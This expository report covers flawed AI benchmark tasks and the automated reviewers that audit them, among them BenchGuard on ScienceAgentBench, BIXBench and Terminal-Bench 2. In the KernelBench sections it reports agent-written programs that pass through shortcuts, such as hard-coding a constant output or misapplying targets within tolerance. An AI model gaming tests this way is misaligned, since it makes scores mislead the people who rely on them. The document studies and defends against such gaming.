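KernelBench's developers preferred to repair tasks where they could. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes chains whose steps cancelled each other out, such as a softmax applied after an average had reduced the data to a single number. The developers reordered the steps and restored missing ones so that every output should vary with the input. However, three tasks with constant outputs seem to have remained after the repair, because Zhang and colleagues were evidently using the enlarged tasks from v0.1. The ReLU task they tested has an input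 of 1.6 billion numbers, far too many to process in the 0.013 milliseconds that the original task took.

### Long calculations with short equivalents

A task can pass every filter in the table and still be trivial. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, a November study of AI agents that improve their own solutions, excluded the three constant tasks and eight others that algebra can greatly simplify. In problem 14, the reference program multiplies an input x by every row Wⱼ of a weight matrix, adds up the results, halves the sum and multiplies it by a constant s. Adding up the rows first gives the same answer:

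Σⱼ (x · Wⱼ) · s/2 = x · (Σⱼ Wⱼ) · s/2.

With 1,000 rows of 1,000 weights, the left side needs a million multiplications for each input. Once the program has added up the rows, the right side needs about a thousand, and the program can reuse the sum of the rows for every input. Because the output varies with the input, filters that detect constant outputs cannot detect this shortcut.

Researchers disagree about whether these tasks are defective. Tam and colleagues excluded them because the score depends mainly on spotting the algebraic simplification. Zhang and colleagues kept problems 18, 42 and 44, which the best models sped up more than tenfold, because the programs still do real computation on the input. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab kept redundant operations that reflect ordinary use or raise interesting edge cases. Noticing an unnecessary calculation is a valuable programming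 skill, so I think the tasks are fair if the benchmark claims to measure optimisation in general, but they are poor evidence of skill in writing GPU code.

A repair can also turn a degenerate task into a trivial one. In the original version of problem 13, the softmax received a single number, so its output was always 1. One program that hard-coded this value ran 124 times faster than the reference. Tam and colleagues list problem 13 among the tasks that algebra can simplify, not among those with constant outputs, so the v0.1 repair apparently made the output depend on the input but left a shortcut.

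### Asking a language model to find wasteful calculations

To find shortcuts that still produce varied output, Lange and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, check the reference programs in Levels 1 and 2 for inefficient baselines and steps that do not affect the result. The model and the numerical filters together flagged 88 tasks in the published lists, 62 of them on the model's judgement alone.

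The three constant tasks show that each method can catch tasks that the other misses. The numerical filters flagged problems 23 and 80, which the model passed. The model flagged problem 83, which had passed all the numerical filters. Problem 83 should have failed every filter because its output is zero. The filters may have run on different code or settings, or the list may contain an error.

The model's other verdicts are harder to trust, because Wiedemann and colleagues looked more closely and found that some were wrong. They also argue that an inefficient baseline is no reason to remove a task, because every solver competes against the same baseline. For example, the model flagged a task that computes GELU, another neural network function, in seven separate steps. Zhang and colleagues present the same task as an example of genuine optimisation, in which GPT-5.5 combined the steps into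 one and made the program 8.5 times faster.

Lange and colleagues' average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 when all flagged tasks were excluded. Cheating does not account for the whole drop, because although some of the excluded tasks had constant answers, others simply left more room for improvement.

Reading can also reveal kinds of degeneracy that no existing filter covers. Zhang and colleagues had two models read 453 fast programs that had passed all their tests. Both models flagged the same six, and manual review confirmed four as improper shortcuts. One of these programs was written for a task that averages an error measure over a 32,768 × 32,768 table. Each column has its own target, but the program applied the targets to the rows. The correct and incorrect averages, each taken over about a billion random entries, agreed to within the tolerance, so the program passed under all four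 input versions.

Once someone has described this problem, a program can test for it. It could shuffle the targets, rerun the reference program and flag the task if the answer changes by less than the tolerance. The same test would work on the inputs of many other tasks. It would also flag calculations where order should not matter, such as a plain sum, so someone would have to review the flagged tasks.

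Another of the four confirmed shortcuts is debatable. The task computes running products of 32,768 random numbers between 0 and 1. The products shrink so quickly that the computer rounds them to zero within about 150 steps, so more than 99% of the correct output is zero. GPT-5.5's program stops multiplying when it reaches zero and fills in the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected that this would give wrong results for inputs whose product never reaches zero, but in that case the program would not stop early. GPT-5.5, as the other reviewer, correctly made the narrower objection that the result can differ if an infinite or undefined value appears later in the list. The program is right for ordinary numbers, and the task's inputs are the bigger problem.

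### Proving conditions that are always true

Proof tasks can be degenerate even though their evaluators are extremely strict. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs proofs for Verus, a tool that checks whether a Rust program meets its specification. The specification has preconditions, which must hold when the program starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it finishes. One example program adds up the numbers from 1 to n, with the precondition n ≥ 0 and the postcondition result = n(n + 1)/2.

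That precondition is a tautology, a statement that is always true, because n is a natural number and can't be negative. It is harmless here because it just allows every input. A tautological postcondition would ruin the task. If a generator wrote result ≥ 0 for a result that is also a natural number, a program that always returns 7 would satisfy it. Verus would correctly accept the proof, but that wouldn't show that the program adds. A precondition that no input can meet, such as n < 0, is just as bad, because with no allowed inputs, no postcondition can fail.

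Yang and colleagues use counterexamples to repair failed proofs. A counterexample is a set of concrete values for which the assumptions A hold and the required conclusion C does not:

A ∧ ¬C.

The same idea could test a specification before anyone attempts a proof. A program would keep the preconditions and variable types as assumptions, leave out the code's implementation, and use an automatic solver to search for a result that violates the postcondition. For the sum, n = 2 and result = 0 would be a violation. The postcondition result ≥ 0 has no violation, so it is a tautology. A search for any input that meets the preconditions would catch preconditions that are impossible to satisfy. The solver may also return "unknown", as it often does on the complex queries that Verus produces, and such cases would need review.

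This test misses conditions that are weak but not tautological. For example, a program that returns its input `n` satisfies the postcondition `result ≥ n`. To find such trivial tasks, developers can submit a few very simple programs and see whether Verus accepts any of them.

### Simple baselines and the clinic's leaking column

A prediction task has a fixed set of records and no reference function to run on new inputs, but developers can still test the mapping with deliberately crude baselines. One kind ignores the input and always predicts the most common answer or the average. Another uses a single column. For each column, a program fits a small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) to the training split and scores its predictions on the test split.

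In the clinic task, the baseline that ignores the input is 90% accurate. Suppose the column in defect (c), which staff filled in after the appointment, contains the patient's check-in time. It is blank for everyone who missed the appointment, so a decision tree that only checks whether the field is blank gets every prediction right. The program has to treat a blank as a value. If it drops incomplete records first, as many data-cleaning scripts do, it will delete all the missed appointments and miss the defect.

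Accuracy is a poor measure for this test because most columns will score 90% whether or not they carry information. AUC is a better measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen missed appointment gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen kept one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a baseline that ignores the input and 1 for the check-in time.

Developers also need to know how much of the achievable score a column accounts for. Tam and colleagues rescale scores on data science competitions so that a do-nothing submission gets 0 and the threshold for a gold medal gets 100:

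100 × (s − s₀) / (s_gold − s₀).

Generated tasks have no medal thresholds, but the score of a strong model trained on all the columns can replace them. If that model reaches an AUC of 0.75 and a single column reaches 0.70, the column gets 80 out of 100. In the clinic task, both would reach 1, so the check-in time would get 100 and no other column would be needed to make the prediction.

Single-column baselines miss leaks that appear only when columns are combined. The clinic's data might include each patient's total appointments booked and attended, both updated after the visit. Neither total reveals much on its own, but for a patient with only one booking, the difference between them is the answer. Testing pairs of columns would catch this, but a table with 30 columns would need 435 trees instead of 30. Pairwise tests could still miss leaks that depend on three or more columns.

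Baselines are much better at detecting trivial mappings than degenerate ones. If a baseline succeeds by using a shortcut, that proves the task has one. But if no model beats the baseline that ignores the input, the answers may be unrelated to the data, the task may be hard, or there may be too few records to learn from.

A high single-column score doesn't prove that a task is defective either. Suppose the clinic sends a text message the day before each appointment, and patients who reply almost always come. A column of these replies could score nearly as well as the check-in time, but it is legitimate because the clinic has the replies before the appointment. A program that checks only the values may not distinguish the two columns. A reviewer can read the column descriptions and work out when staff would have recorded each one. If the package then lists these times for every column, a program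 can reject any column recorded after the prediction is made.

Developers have to remove the check-in time and should then rerun the baselines, because another column, such as a billing code, may reveal the same thing. They can keep the text-message reply if the clinic would really use it. To check separately whether the task is still hard enough to be useful, they can have agents attempt it.

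## What a language-model reviewer reads for and finds

Even if the clinic task's developers repaired the missing column, separated the patients and removed the check-in time, defect (d) would remain. The instruction asks for a ranking of patients by risk, but the evaluator measures accuracy. None of the checks described so far would detect this, because all the scripts run, the hidden answers are correct and nothing leaks. In a semantic review, a language model looks for such defects by reading the instruction and the evaluator side by side, using its knowledge of what a ranking is.

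BenchGuard, an auditing tool by Tu and colleagues, is a well-documented example. They tested it on existing benchmarks but also suggest using such reviews to screen tasks in pipelines that generate them.

### What the reviewer receives

For each task, BenchGuard puts the instruction, the reference program, the evaluation script, and descriptions of the data and the environment into one prompt. The program and the script have line numbers so that the reviewer can cite specific lines. The reviewer replies once, in at most 4,096 tokens, and runs no code. Fixed programs check for simpler faults at the same time.

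The reviewer sees the parts of each task hidden from the solver, because many defects are mismatches between a visible part and a hidden one. It reads each task separately, so it can't notice that two tasks are near copies.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) lets the reviewer open the files itself. One agent downloads the benchmark and records where each task's instruction, solution, tests and environment are. A second agent then inspects those files with command-line tools and is instructed not to draw conclusions from file names alone. This suits tasks whose files are too large to fit into one prompt, but it costs about $0.60 per task. BenchGuard's most expensive model cost less than $0.12 per task, though on different benchmarks.

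A reviewer can also read the reference solution's output. *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates scientific data-analysis tasks and uses GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that can read charts as well as text, to check whether each reference solution's output is complete and meaningful. In a comparison on 52 tasks, the model accepted none that a human annotator had rejected, but it rejected four that the annotator had accepted.

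*AgentSuite* describes another auditing pipeline that checks for mismatches between connected parts of a task. The pipeline treats the agent's tools as one of those parts, because a tool that returns a wrong result can spoil an otherwise sound task.

### BenchGuard's six phases

BenchGuard's prompt takes the reviewer through six phases:

1. Work out from the instruction which output, metric and calculation the task requires.
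2. Trace the reference program line by line and check its method, metric, files, columns and output format.
3. Trace the evaluation script and check whether it measures what the instruction requests, accepts every valid format and uses suitable tolerances.
4. Look for missing information, contradictions and impossible requirements in the instruction.
5. Look for wrong paths, missing software and unrealistic demands on time or network access.
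6. Merge duplicate findings, remove those about details the solver can look up, and write the report.

Phases 2 to 5 produce only notes. The order probably helps, because the reviewer has to state what the instruction requires before analysing the program. If it started with the program, it might take the program's choices for granted, as a task's author often does.

In phase 4, the reviewer separates details that a solver can discover from choices that it would have to guess. Column and file names don't count as missing if the solver can find them by opening the data, but an unstated statistical method or threshold does. In the clinic task, the instruction doesn't need to list the columns, but it should state whether a cancelled appointment counts as missed if the data don't make this clear.

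### Comparing the clinic's instruction with its metric

The reviewer finds defect (d) by comparing its notes from phases 1 and 3. In phase 1, it notes that the solver has to order the patients by risk, perhaps so that staff can phone the riskiest ones first. In phase 3, it reaches the line of `metric.py` that calculates the share of correct yes-or-no predictions.

The two can give very different results. Only 10% of the clinic's patients miss their appointments, so even a good model might give its riskiest patients just a 40% probability of missing theirs. With the usual cut-off of 50%, this model predicts that everyone will attend and is 90% accurate. A model that ranks the same patients in reverse order, with the same range of probabilities, is also 90% accurate. But if the good model's AUC (the measure used earlier to test single columns) is 0.8, the reversed model's is 0.2.

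The reviewer can recognise a request for a ranking whether the instruction says "rank the patients" or "list the patients most likely to stay away first". A fixed program that rejected any task scored by accuracy whose instruction contained "rank" would miss the second wording. It would also wrongly reject a task that merely describes the clinic as high-ranking.

ScienceAgentBench, the set of scientific data-analysis tasks, had a similar defect in task 9, whose parts were inconsistent about whether to use Pearson's r or R². Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, while R², when used to score predictions, also penalises them for being too high or too low. If every prediction is 10 units too high, r is still 1, but R² is below 1 and may be negative. The two names are easy to confuse, and a program that calculates the wrong one runs without errors.

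### One fix or several

A reviewer might write three notes about defect (d): the metric ignores the order of the patients, the sample submission contains yes-or-no predictions instead of risk scores, and the instruction never mentions accuracy. BenchGuard has two rules for deciding how many findings to report. Under the one-fix test, the reviewer reports concerns as one defect if a single fix would resolve them all. Under the split test, two concerns are separate defects if someone could fix one without fixing the other.

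The number of defects can depend on the fix. If the developers change the instruction to request yes-or-no predictions, all three concerns disappear, so there is one defect. If they change the metric to AUC, the sample submission is still wrong, so there are two. The person repairing the task can probably work with either report. But two reviewers can understand a task equally well and still report different numbers of findings, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a more thorough review.

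### Severity, confidence and the form of the verdict

BenchGuard's verdict is a list of findings, which may be empty. Each finding gives the location and subtype of the defect, describes it, cites the relevant file, lines and code, and proposes a repair. It also includes a severity, a confidence and a label of "bug" or "warning". The reviewer must use "warning" if it can't show that the problem would affect scores.

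| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Critical severity | The task is impossible or fundamentally broken |
| High severity | The defect changes the scores of valid solutions |
| Medium severity | The defect affects some valid approaches |
| Low severity | The problem is minor or concerns a rare case |
| "Confirmed", 0.8 to 1.0 | A particular line contradicts a particular statement |
| "Likely", 0.55 to 0.79 | The discrepancy is clear but takes some inference |
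| "Possible", 0.3 to 0.54 | The pattern is suspicious and an expert should check it |

The reviewer leaves out anything with a confidence below 0.3. It would probably report defect (d) as a high-severity bug with "confirmed" confidence, since the line that calculates accuracy contradicts the request for a ranking.

The label "confirmed" is misleading because it only means that the model is confident. Tu and colleagues warn that the confidence scores are not calibrated, so findings scored at 0.9 may be correct much less than 90% of the time. They want experts to decide on each finding. An automatic pipeline needs a rule instead, such as rejecting every task that has a high-severity bug with a confidence above 0.8, and its developers would have to test that threshold on tasks with known defects.

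Wang and colleagues use a simpler scale, from 0 for no problem to 2 for a major one. Their reviewer must imagine giving the instruction, without the tests, to five competent developers in the field. If the tests would reject most of their solutions, the task has a defect. This is more precise than asking whether an instruction is clear. A vague instruction gets 0 if the expected approach is standard, and 1 if a competent developer could work it out with some effort. It gets 2 if essential information is missing or misleading, or if the tests measure something other than what the instruction asks for. The clinic task would get a 2, because competent data scientists asked for a ranking would submit risk scores, which the evaluator does not measure properly.

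### Defects found by reading

Three of BenchGuard's cases show how much understanding it can take to find a defect. In the ScienceAgentBench task whose instruction names the wrong file of heart recordings, the recommended repair is to name the file that comes with the task. So a fixed program could probably have found this defect by extracting the file names from the instruction and looking for them in the data folder, but the language model was useful because nobody had written that check.

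The flaw in the task that requests SMILES strings but checks for drug names is harder to detect with a fixed program. If the reference program outputs drug names, it earns full marks, so running it does not reveal the conflict. A test would have to distinguish a name such as "Foscarnet" from a SMILES string. Someone could write that test, but the next task might confuse country codes with country names.

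The third case comes from BIXBench, the collection of bioinformatics tasks. The instruction refers to all genes whose activity differs significantly between groups, but the reference program first drops two samples, KL3 and WL3. A solver that uses every sample may find a different set of genes. A program can detect the missing samples, but removing bad samples is normal in biology. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether the solver had any reason to remove these two, and the instruction gives no sign that it should.

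Tu and colleagues tested five models, and all of them flagged the missing samples, but experts who had reviewed the benchmark left the question unchanged. The experts may have overlooked the problem or thought that a competent biologist would exclude the samples. Tu and colleagues therefore call it a strong possible inconsistency rather than a confirmed defect.

### The ScienceAgentBench experiment

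Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard on all 102 tasks in ScienceAgentBench, using five models separately: Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 of the defects the audit found. These include a wrong deforestation rate in a reference program, a wrong output path, and an analysis method that the instruction never specified.

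The researchers then measured how many of the 12 each model found. From the task package alone, Opus 4.6 identified 10 exactly (83%), and the other four models identified 7 each (58%). Together they found 11. Auditing all the tasks with all five models cost $22.72.

The experiment shows that BenchGuard found 12 real defects that several rounds of human review had missed, and that a single model may miss several defects that the others find. The percentages don't measure what share of the benchmark's defects BenchGuard can find, because all 12 came from BenchGuard's own audit, and a defect that every model overlooked could not be on the list. If the benchmark contained 24 defects and every model overlooked the same 12, the reported percentages would be the same.

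When the reviewer also received an agent's program for the task, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 each identified 10 of the 12, and Opus 4.6 identified 11. The program shows how the agent understood the instruction, which can expose an assumption that the reviewer shared with the task's author. Even with the program, only Opus 4.6 found the defect in which test data had contaminated the reference solution.

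According to Moussa and colleagues, the ScienceAgentBench team then repaired the tasks by changing nine instructions and updating the reference programs or results of three other tasks. The SMILES task now asks for drug names. In four of the 12 cases, the team changed a different part of the task from the one Tu and colleagues had identified as defective. For example, Tu and colleagues had attributed the confusion between r and R² to the reference solution, but the team corrected the instruction. In these cases the reviewer had found a real inconsistency, but someone who knew the task's purpose still had to decide which part was right.

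The repairs changed scores only slightly. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 went from 44.1% to 45.1%, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 went from 43.1% to 45.1%, a difference of one or two tasks. That is much less than the 12% of tasks with confirmed defects. Agents may have failed many of these tasks for other reasons, and some defects may not have stopped a good solution from passing.

### The BIXBench experiment

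BIXBench is a better test because people had separately compiled a list of its problems. Phylo, which develops AI agents for biology, had found that even the best agents did poorly on the full benchmark. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* reports that its own agent led with 52.2% accuracy. To distinguish the agents' mistakes from the benchmark's, Phylo and several domain experts reviewed a sample of questions and published a corrected set of 50.

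The experts had revised the question, the answer or both in 17 of the 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues, then ran BenchGuard on the tasks to see how many of them it would find. They report that the experts made the revisions independently of BenchGuard, although four of the six researchers list Phylo as an affiliation.

Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each finding matched an issue the experts had raised. A match was exact if both described the same underlying problem, and partial if the finding pointed to the right area without identifying the problem.

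| Reviewer | Exact matches, of 24 | Exact or partial, of 24 | Findings | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 23 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 14 | 43 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 21 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 19 | 66 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 14 | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five combined | 20 | 23 | 383 | $14.38 |

The best single model exactly matched 54% of the issues, and the five models together matched 83%. The whole audit took less than 12 minutes, so using several models is practical. However, the models tend to miss the same issues. All five missed four issues, when about one would be expected if their misses were independent. Requiring models to agree gives a shorter list but loses much of the benefit of using several. Only 15 issues had exact matches from at least two models, and only 11 had them from at least three, which is fewer than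 Opus 4.6 found alone.

The partial matches are weaker evidence. Gemini 3 Flash, the cheapest model, matched 23 issues at least partially, but it produced 114 findings, 78 of them about incomplete instructions. Incomplete instructions account for 21 of the 24 expert issues, so a reviewer that reports them for nearly every task will often get at least a partial match. The judge was also prompted to choose "partial" over "unrelated" when in doubt.

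Even the number of exact matches depends on the judge. Of the 24 issues, Gemini 3 Flash counted 20 as exactly matched, GPT-5.4 counted 19 and Sonnet 4.6 counted 17, so the combined result could be 71% instead of 83%. However, the researchers checked by hand every exact match behind their main result and found no mistakes.

The experiment mainly tests whether a reviewer notices missing information, because only three of the listed issues are of another kind. All three concern errors in the reference solution or answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about evaluator defects such as the clinic's wrong metric.

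The experts' list isn't complete either. According to the description of *BixBench-Verified-50*, the experts removed some bad questions and deliberately left others unchanged if a competent specialist could fill in the details. At least one revision was arguably unnecessary. The experts told solvers to report a difference as a decimal rather than a percentage, but the benchmark's judge already accepted both.

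### What the unmatched findings were

Of the 383 findings, 272 did not match any expert issue, even partially. Tu and colleagues sorted them by hand, which took less than an hour:

| Type of finding | Number |
|---|---:|
| General complaints about the evaluator or scoring, with no demonstrated harm | 112 |
| Objections to defensible scientific choices | 48 |
| Requests for information that the environment already supplies | 44 |
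| Valid clarifications that do not affect the score | 44 |
| Strong possible inconsistencies | 24 |

The 24 strong findings came from all five models and contained many duplicates. They described only five different problems:

- The reference program drops the samples KL3 and WL3.
- The instruction asks for genes filtered by statistical significance, but the reference program filters only by the size of the change.
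- The evaluator removes a minus sign from answers, which could make a negative number look positive.
- The evaluator's range of accepted numbers has its ends the wrong way round.
- A question about the jackdaw has an expected answer that seems to belong to the zebra finch.

A fixed program could easily find reversed ranges in other tasks by checking that each lower limit is below the upper one, so developers can use reviews to discover new deterministic checks. The jackdaw question, by contrast, requires some understanding of which answer belongs to which bird.

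Tu and colleagues also report the share of each model's findings that matched an expert issue, which ranges from 23% to 47% for exact matches and from 56% to 83% when partial matches are included. This match rate can understate precision, the share of findings that describe real defects, because a real defect that the experts overlooked does not count as a match. It can also overstate precision, because it covers only the 17 tasks that the experts revised, where a finding has a good chance of matching something.

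The published figures imply that about 163 of the 383 findings concerned those 17 tasks, and 111 of these matched at least partially. The other 220 concerned the 33 tasks that the experts had left unchanged, so the match rate excludes them. All five strong inconsistencies and most of the false alarms are in those 33 tasks.

Adding the 24 strong findings to the 111 matches gives 135 useful findings out of 383, or 35%. Including the 44 valid clarifications raises the share to 47%. These figures are approximate because the researchers judged the unmatched findings themselves and several models often reported the same problem. Someone who reads the combined list should expect to dismiss at least half of it. That is acceptable when an expert needs an hour to sort the findings for 50 tasks. It would be a serious problem for a pipeline that automatically rejected every task with a finding, since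 the models together produced more than seven findings per task.

### A second reviewer and an independent set of fixes

Wang and colleagues ran their own reviewer on the same two sets of issues, with the same model (Opus 4.6) and the same judging procedure. On ScienceAgentBench, it found 10 of the 12 defects, as did BenchGuard. On BIXBench, it exactly matched 15 of the 24 issues, and BenchGuard matched 13. A difference of two issues is too small to show that opening the files is better than receiving everything in one prompt. The similar results suggest that BenchGuard's performance does not depend on the details of its six-phase prompt.

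Wang and colleagues also had a set of defects that neither tool had helped to find. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of command-line tasks, had proposed fixes to 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues counted 21 separate issues among these, excluding routine changes such as giving a task more memory. Their reviewer found 14 of the issues exactly (67%), or 17 counting partial matches. It had recordings of agents' attempts as well as the task files, so it might have found fewer from the files alone.

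To estimate precision, the researchers checked 56 findings that the reviewer had rated major after reading only the task files. They judged 73% right and 91% at least partly right. For 30 minor findings, the figures were 63% and 83%. These figures are much higher than the rough estimate for BenchGuard, but that estimate covers findings of every severity from five models.

Wang and colleagues then applied the reviewer to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged 25.7% of them for a major problem. If a quarter of those flags were false alarms, nearly one in five of all the tasks would still have a major problem. However, the hand-checked sample came from only 12 benchmarks and may not represent the rest.

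The rate was lowest for mathematics, at 13%, and highest for safety and alignment, at 42%. About two thirds of the problems in mathematics tasks were in the instructions. A typical mathematics task has one numerical answer that a program can check, so little can go wrong in the evaluator. Safety tasks often rely on a model judge and a list of criteria, and about half of their problems were in the evaluator.

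### Questions for different kinds of task

A general reviewer such as BenchGuard looks for any defect in the package, while reviewers in generation pipelines often answer a few questions that fit the purpose of the tasks. For example, Tan and colleagues, whose SKT pipeline generates tasks that require agent skills, ask their reviewer different questions than Kim and colleagues do, whose Terminal-Bench-LILT tests programming in languages other than English.

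| SKT | Terminal-Bench-LILT |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction specify what to produce and where to save it? | Do the native-language and English instructions agree? |
| Does the local environment contain all the information needed? | Can a solver infer every tested behaviour from the task materials or common local knowledge? |
| Do the visible materials reveal the answer, the scoring logic or a crucial rule from the skill files? | Does the task belong to the category its author claims? |

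In both pipelines, fixed programs first check the files and run the reference solution, which leaves the reviewer with questions about meaning. For example, a program can check that an instruction exists in both Korean and English, but not that the two versions make the same request.

The pipelines differ most in how they treat missing information. SKT requires everything the solver needs to be in the local environment, which includes the skill files. Terminal-Bench-LILT deliberately leaves out things that a local programmer would know, to test whether an agent knows them too. The Czech line-breaking task would probably fail SKT's review, because its hidden tests cover typographic rules that aren't in the solver's files. It is sound by Terminal-Bench-LILT's standards, because the rules form a limited set that a competent Czech programmer can be expected to know.

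But Kim and colleagues don't accept every omission. One German task asks for a program that assigns the correct rate of value-added tax to products. The tax law has so many exceptions that no ordinary programmer would know them all, so the instruction specifies the date of the law and the list of products, and the tests stay within these limits. Without these limits, the missing information would be a defect.

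The same gap in an instruction can therefore be a defect in one benchmark and what a task is meant to test in another. A reviewer needs to know what the benchmark is meant to measure and what its intended solvers should already know. The developers can state the benchmark's purpose in the prompt, but deciding what solvers should already know often takes judgement. Kim and colleagues use feedback from their human reviewers to refine the criteria that their review agents apply.

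## Reviewer errors and the effect of repeated repair

A reviewer can reject a sound task or accept a defective one, even when given the benchmark's purpose. Either error can do further damage in a pipeline that repairs rejected tasks. Another model may rewrite a working task because the reviewer wrongly rejected it. Even when the rejection is correct, the repair may fail and the next review may miss the same defect.

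### False alarms and missed defects

The reviewer that Wang and colleagues built to audit existing benchmarks raised a false alarm about a task in which the solver fills in a spreadsheet about 20 models and gives a source for each. The task's rules rank official websites and blogs first, official code repositories second, and papers third. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, the evaluator accepts only the address of a private user's copy of the repository. The reviewer rated this a major defect because a solver that follows the rules would fail.

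A person who checked the finding disagreed with it. Wang and colleagues don't give the person's reasons, so the reviewer may have been right. But its report on this task cites files and explains the harm just as its accepted reports do, so a pipeline could not detect from the text that an expert would dispute the finding.

The reviewer has to excuse gaps that a specialist could fill from domain conventions. It can raise a false alarm if it doesn't know the standard approach, or miss a real gap if it assumes too much shared knowledge. Specialist knowledge can also reveal defects that ordinary checks cannot. In one art question, the answer key gave "royal palace" as the place a painting was made for. The reviewer recognised the painting as Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, which was made for a convent in Florence, so the correct option was "religious institution".

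The reviewer completely missed four of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed:

- An evaluator accepted software built with one standard tool but not with another that was equally valid.
- An evaluator required a database file to stay unchanged, but the instruction did not forbid changing it.
- Leftover installation files allowed solvers to cheat.
- An evaluator loaded models through a Python package that could not open some valid ones.

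The last defect is hard to find by reading, because the code looks reasonable until someone runs it on such a model.

### Comparing the audit with people

Wang and colleagues gave the most weight to cases where people had acted on a defect without seeing the audit. Besides the Terminal-Bench 2 fixes, they used OpenAI's decision to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs. OpenAI had named two tasks as examples of unreliable grading, and the reviewer flagged both. The reviewer did not search the web, but its underlying model could have seen discussions of these tasks in training.

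The share of findings that people confirmed varied widely:

| Findings | Compared with | Right | At least partly right |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 27 on ScienceAgentBench | List of 12 confirmed defects | 41% | 52% |
| 28 on BIXBench | List of 24 expert issues | 50% | 71% |
| 24 on Terminal-Bench 2 | Maintainers' fixes | 58% | 71% |
| 11 on Terminal-Bench 2 tasks the maintainers left alone | Hand review | 73% | 82% |
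| 25 major ones on SWE-bench Verified | Hand review | 92% | 96% |

Much of this variation probably comes from how the findings were checked, because only the people doing the hand reviews could count a finding as correct when the defect was not already on a list. However, they judged findings presented with evidence and an argument, which may have made them more inclined to agree. The samples are also small. Even for the largest hand review, which covered 56 major findings, the 95% confidence interval for the share that were right is about 60% to 83%.

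The hand reviews covered only the reviewer's findings, so they don't measure how many defects remain in the 59% of tasks that the reviewer marked as clean. The best evidence on missed defects is still the small set of Terminal-Bench 2 fixes.

False alarms can distort a benchmark if developers remove every flagged task. When Wang and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified, the leading system's score rose from 79.2% to 90.8%. Removing only the tasks with major findings raised it to 84.1%. Scores should rise somewhat if defective tasks reject good solutions, but they would also rise if the reviewer mistook difficult tasks for broken ones. This is a particular concern because the reviewer had seen recordings of agents failing. The researchers point out that on most benchmarks the reviewer also flagged many tasks that the agent had passed, so it is unlikely that the flags simply track failure.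 The reviewer may still have flagged some tasks that were hard but sound.

### Verdicts that change and confidence that misleads

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a reviewer may accept a task on one run and reject it on the next. Wang and colleagues do not report repeating an audit under the same conditions, but they compare audits with and without recordings of agents' attempts. On average, 53% of the issues rated major in the audit with recordings were also rated major in the audit without them. Some of this disagreement may be random, but the recordings also contain evidence that the task files do not.

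A steady rejection rate doesn't show that individual verdicts are steady, because a reviewer could reject 20% of tasks on every run but a different set of tasks each time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern among solvers in *AGENTABSTAIN*, a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. They ran two models three times each. The overall scores moved by about three percentage points or less, but the results on individual tasks changed between runs.

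Developers can test whether a reviewer's misses are random or consistent by running it twice on tasks with known defects. If it misses each defect with probability 0.3, independently on each run, its two verdicts will differ on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of tasks on average. If it always misses the same 30%, the verdicts will never differ. The error rate is the same in both cases, but a repair loop will have very different effects.

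Confidence scores would help if they were calibrated, meaning that about 90% of findings with a confidence of 0.9 were correct. BenchGuard's scores are not calibrated, and severity ratings are not a substitute. In Wang and colleagues' hand reviews, 73% of major findings were correct, compared with 63% of minor ones, but the samples are too small to show that the difference is real. Developers who want to reject tasks automatically above some confidence level should first have people check a sample of findings at that level.

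### Mistakes shared by the generator and the reviewer

If the generator counts the clinic's cancelled appointments as missed, as in the earlier example, a reviewer that always makes the same assumption won't notice the error, however many times it repeats the review.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, while random choices among the wrong options would give 33%. In a second dataset with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

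After the researchers accounted for accuracy, models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often in the first dataset and seven in the second. In the first dataset, accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a company, with an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy associated with more than five points of extra agreement. Choosing a strong reviewer from another company may therefore remove only a small part of the overlap.

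The researchers also used each judge's own answers as the key for grading other models. A judge then accepts a wrong answer when it made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer when it got the question wrong. As a result, the judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the judge, and underrated more accurate ones. In a task pipeline, a reviewer that made the same mistake as the generator would let a wrong reference solution through, and a weak reviewer would reject correct answers from a stronger generator.

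To compare models fairly, a measure of shared errors has to allow for accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If the observed share is c and the share expected by chance is e, the excess agreement is

(c − e) / (1 − e).

For an observed share of 94%, this gives (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.67. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* so that it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.

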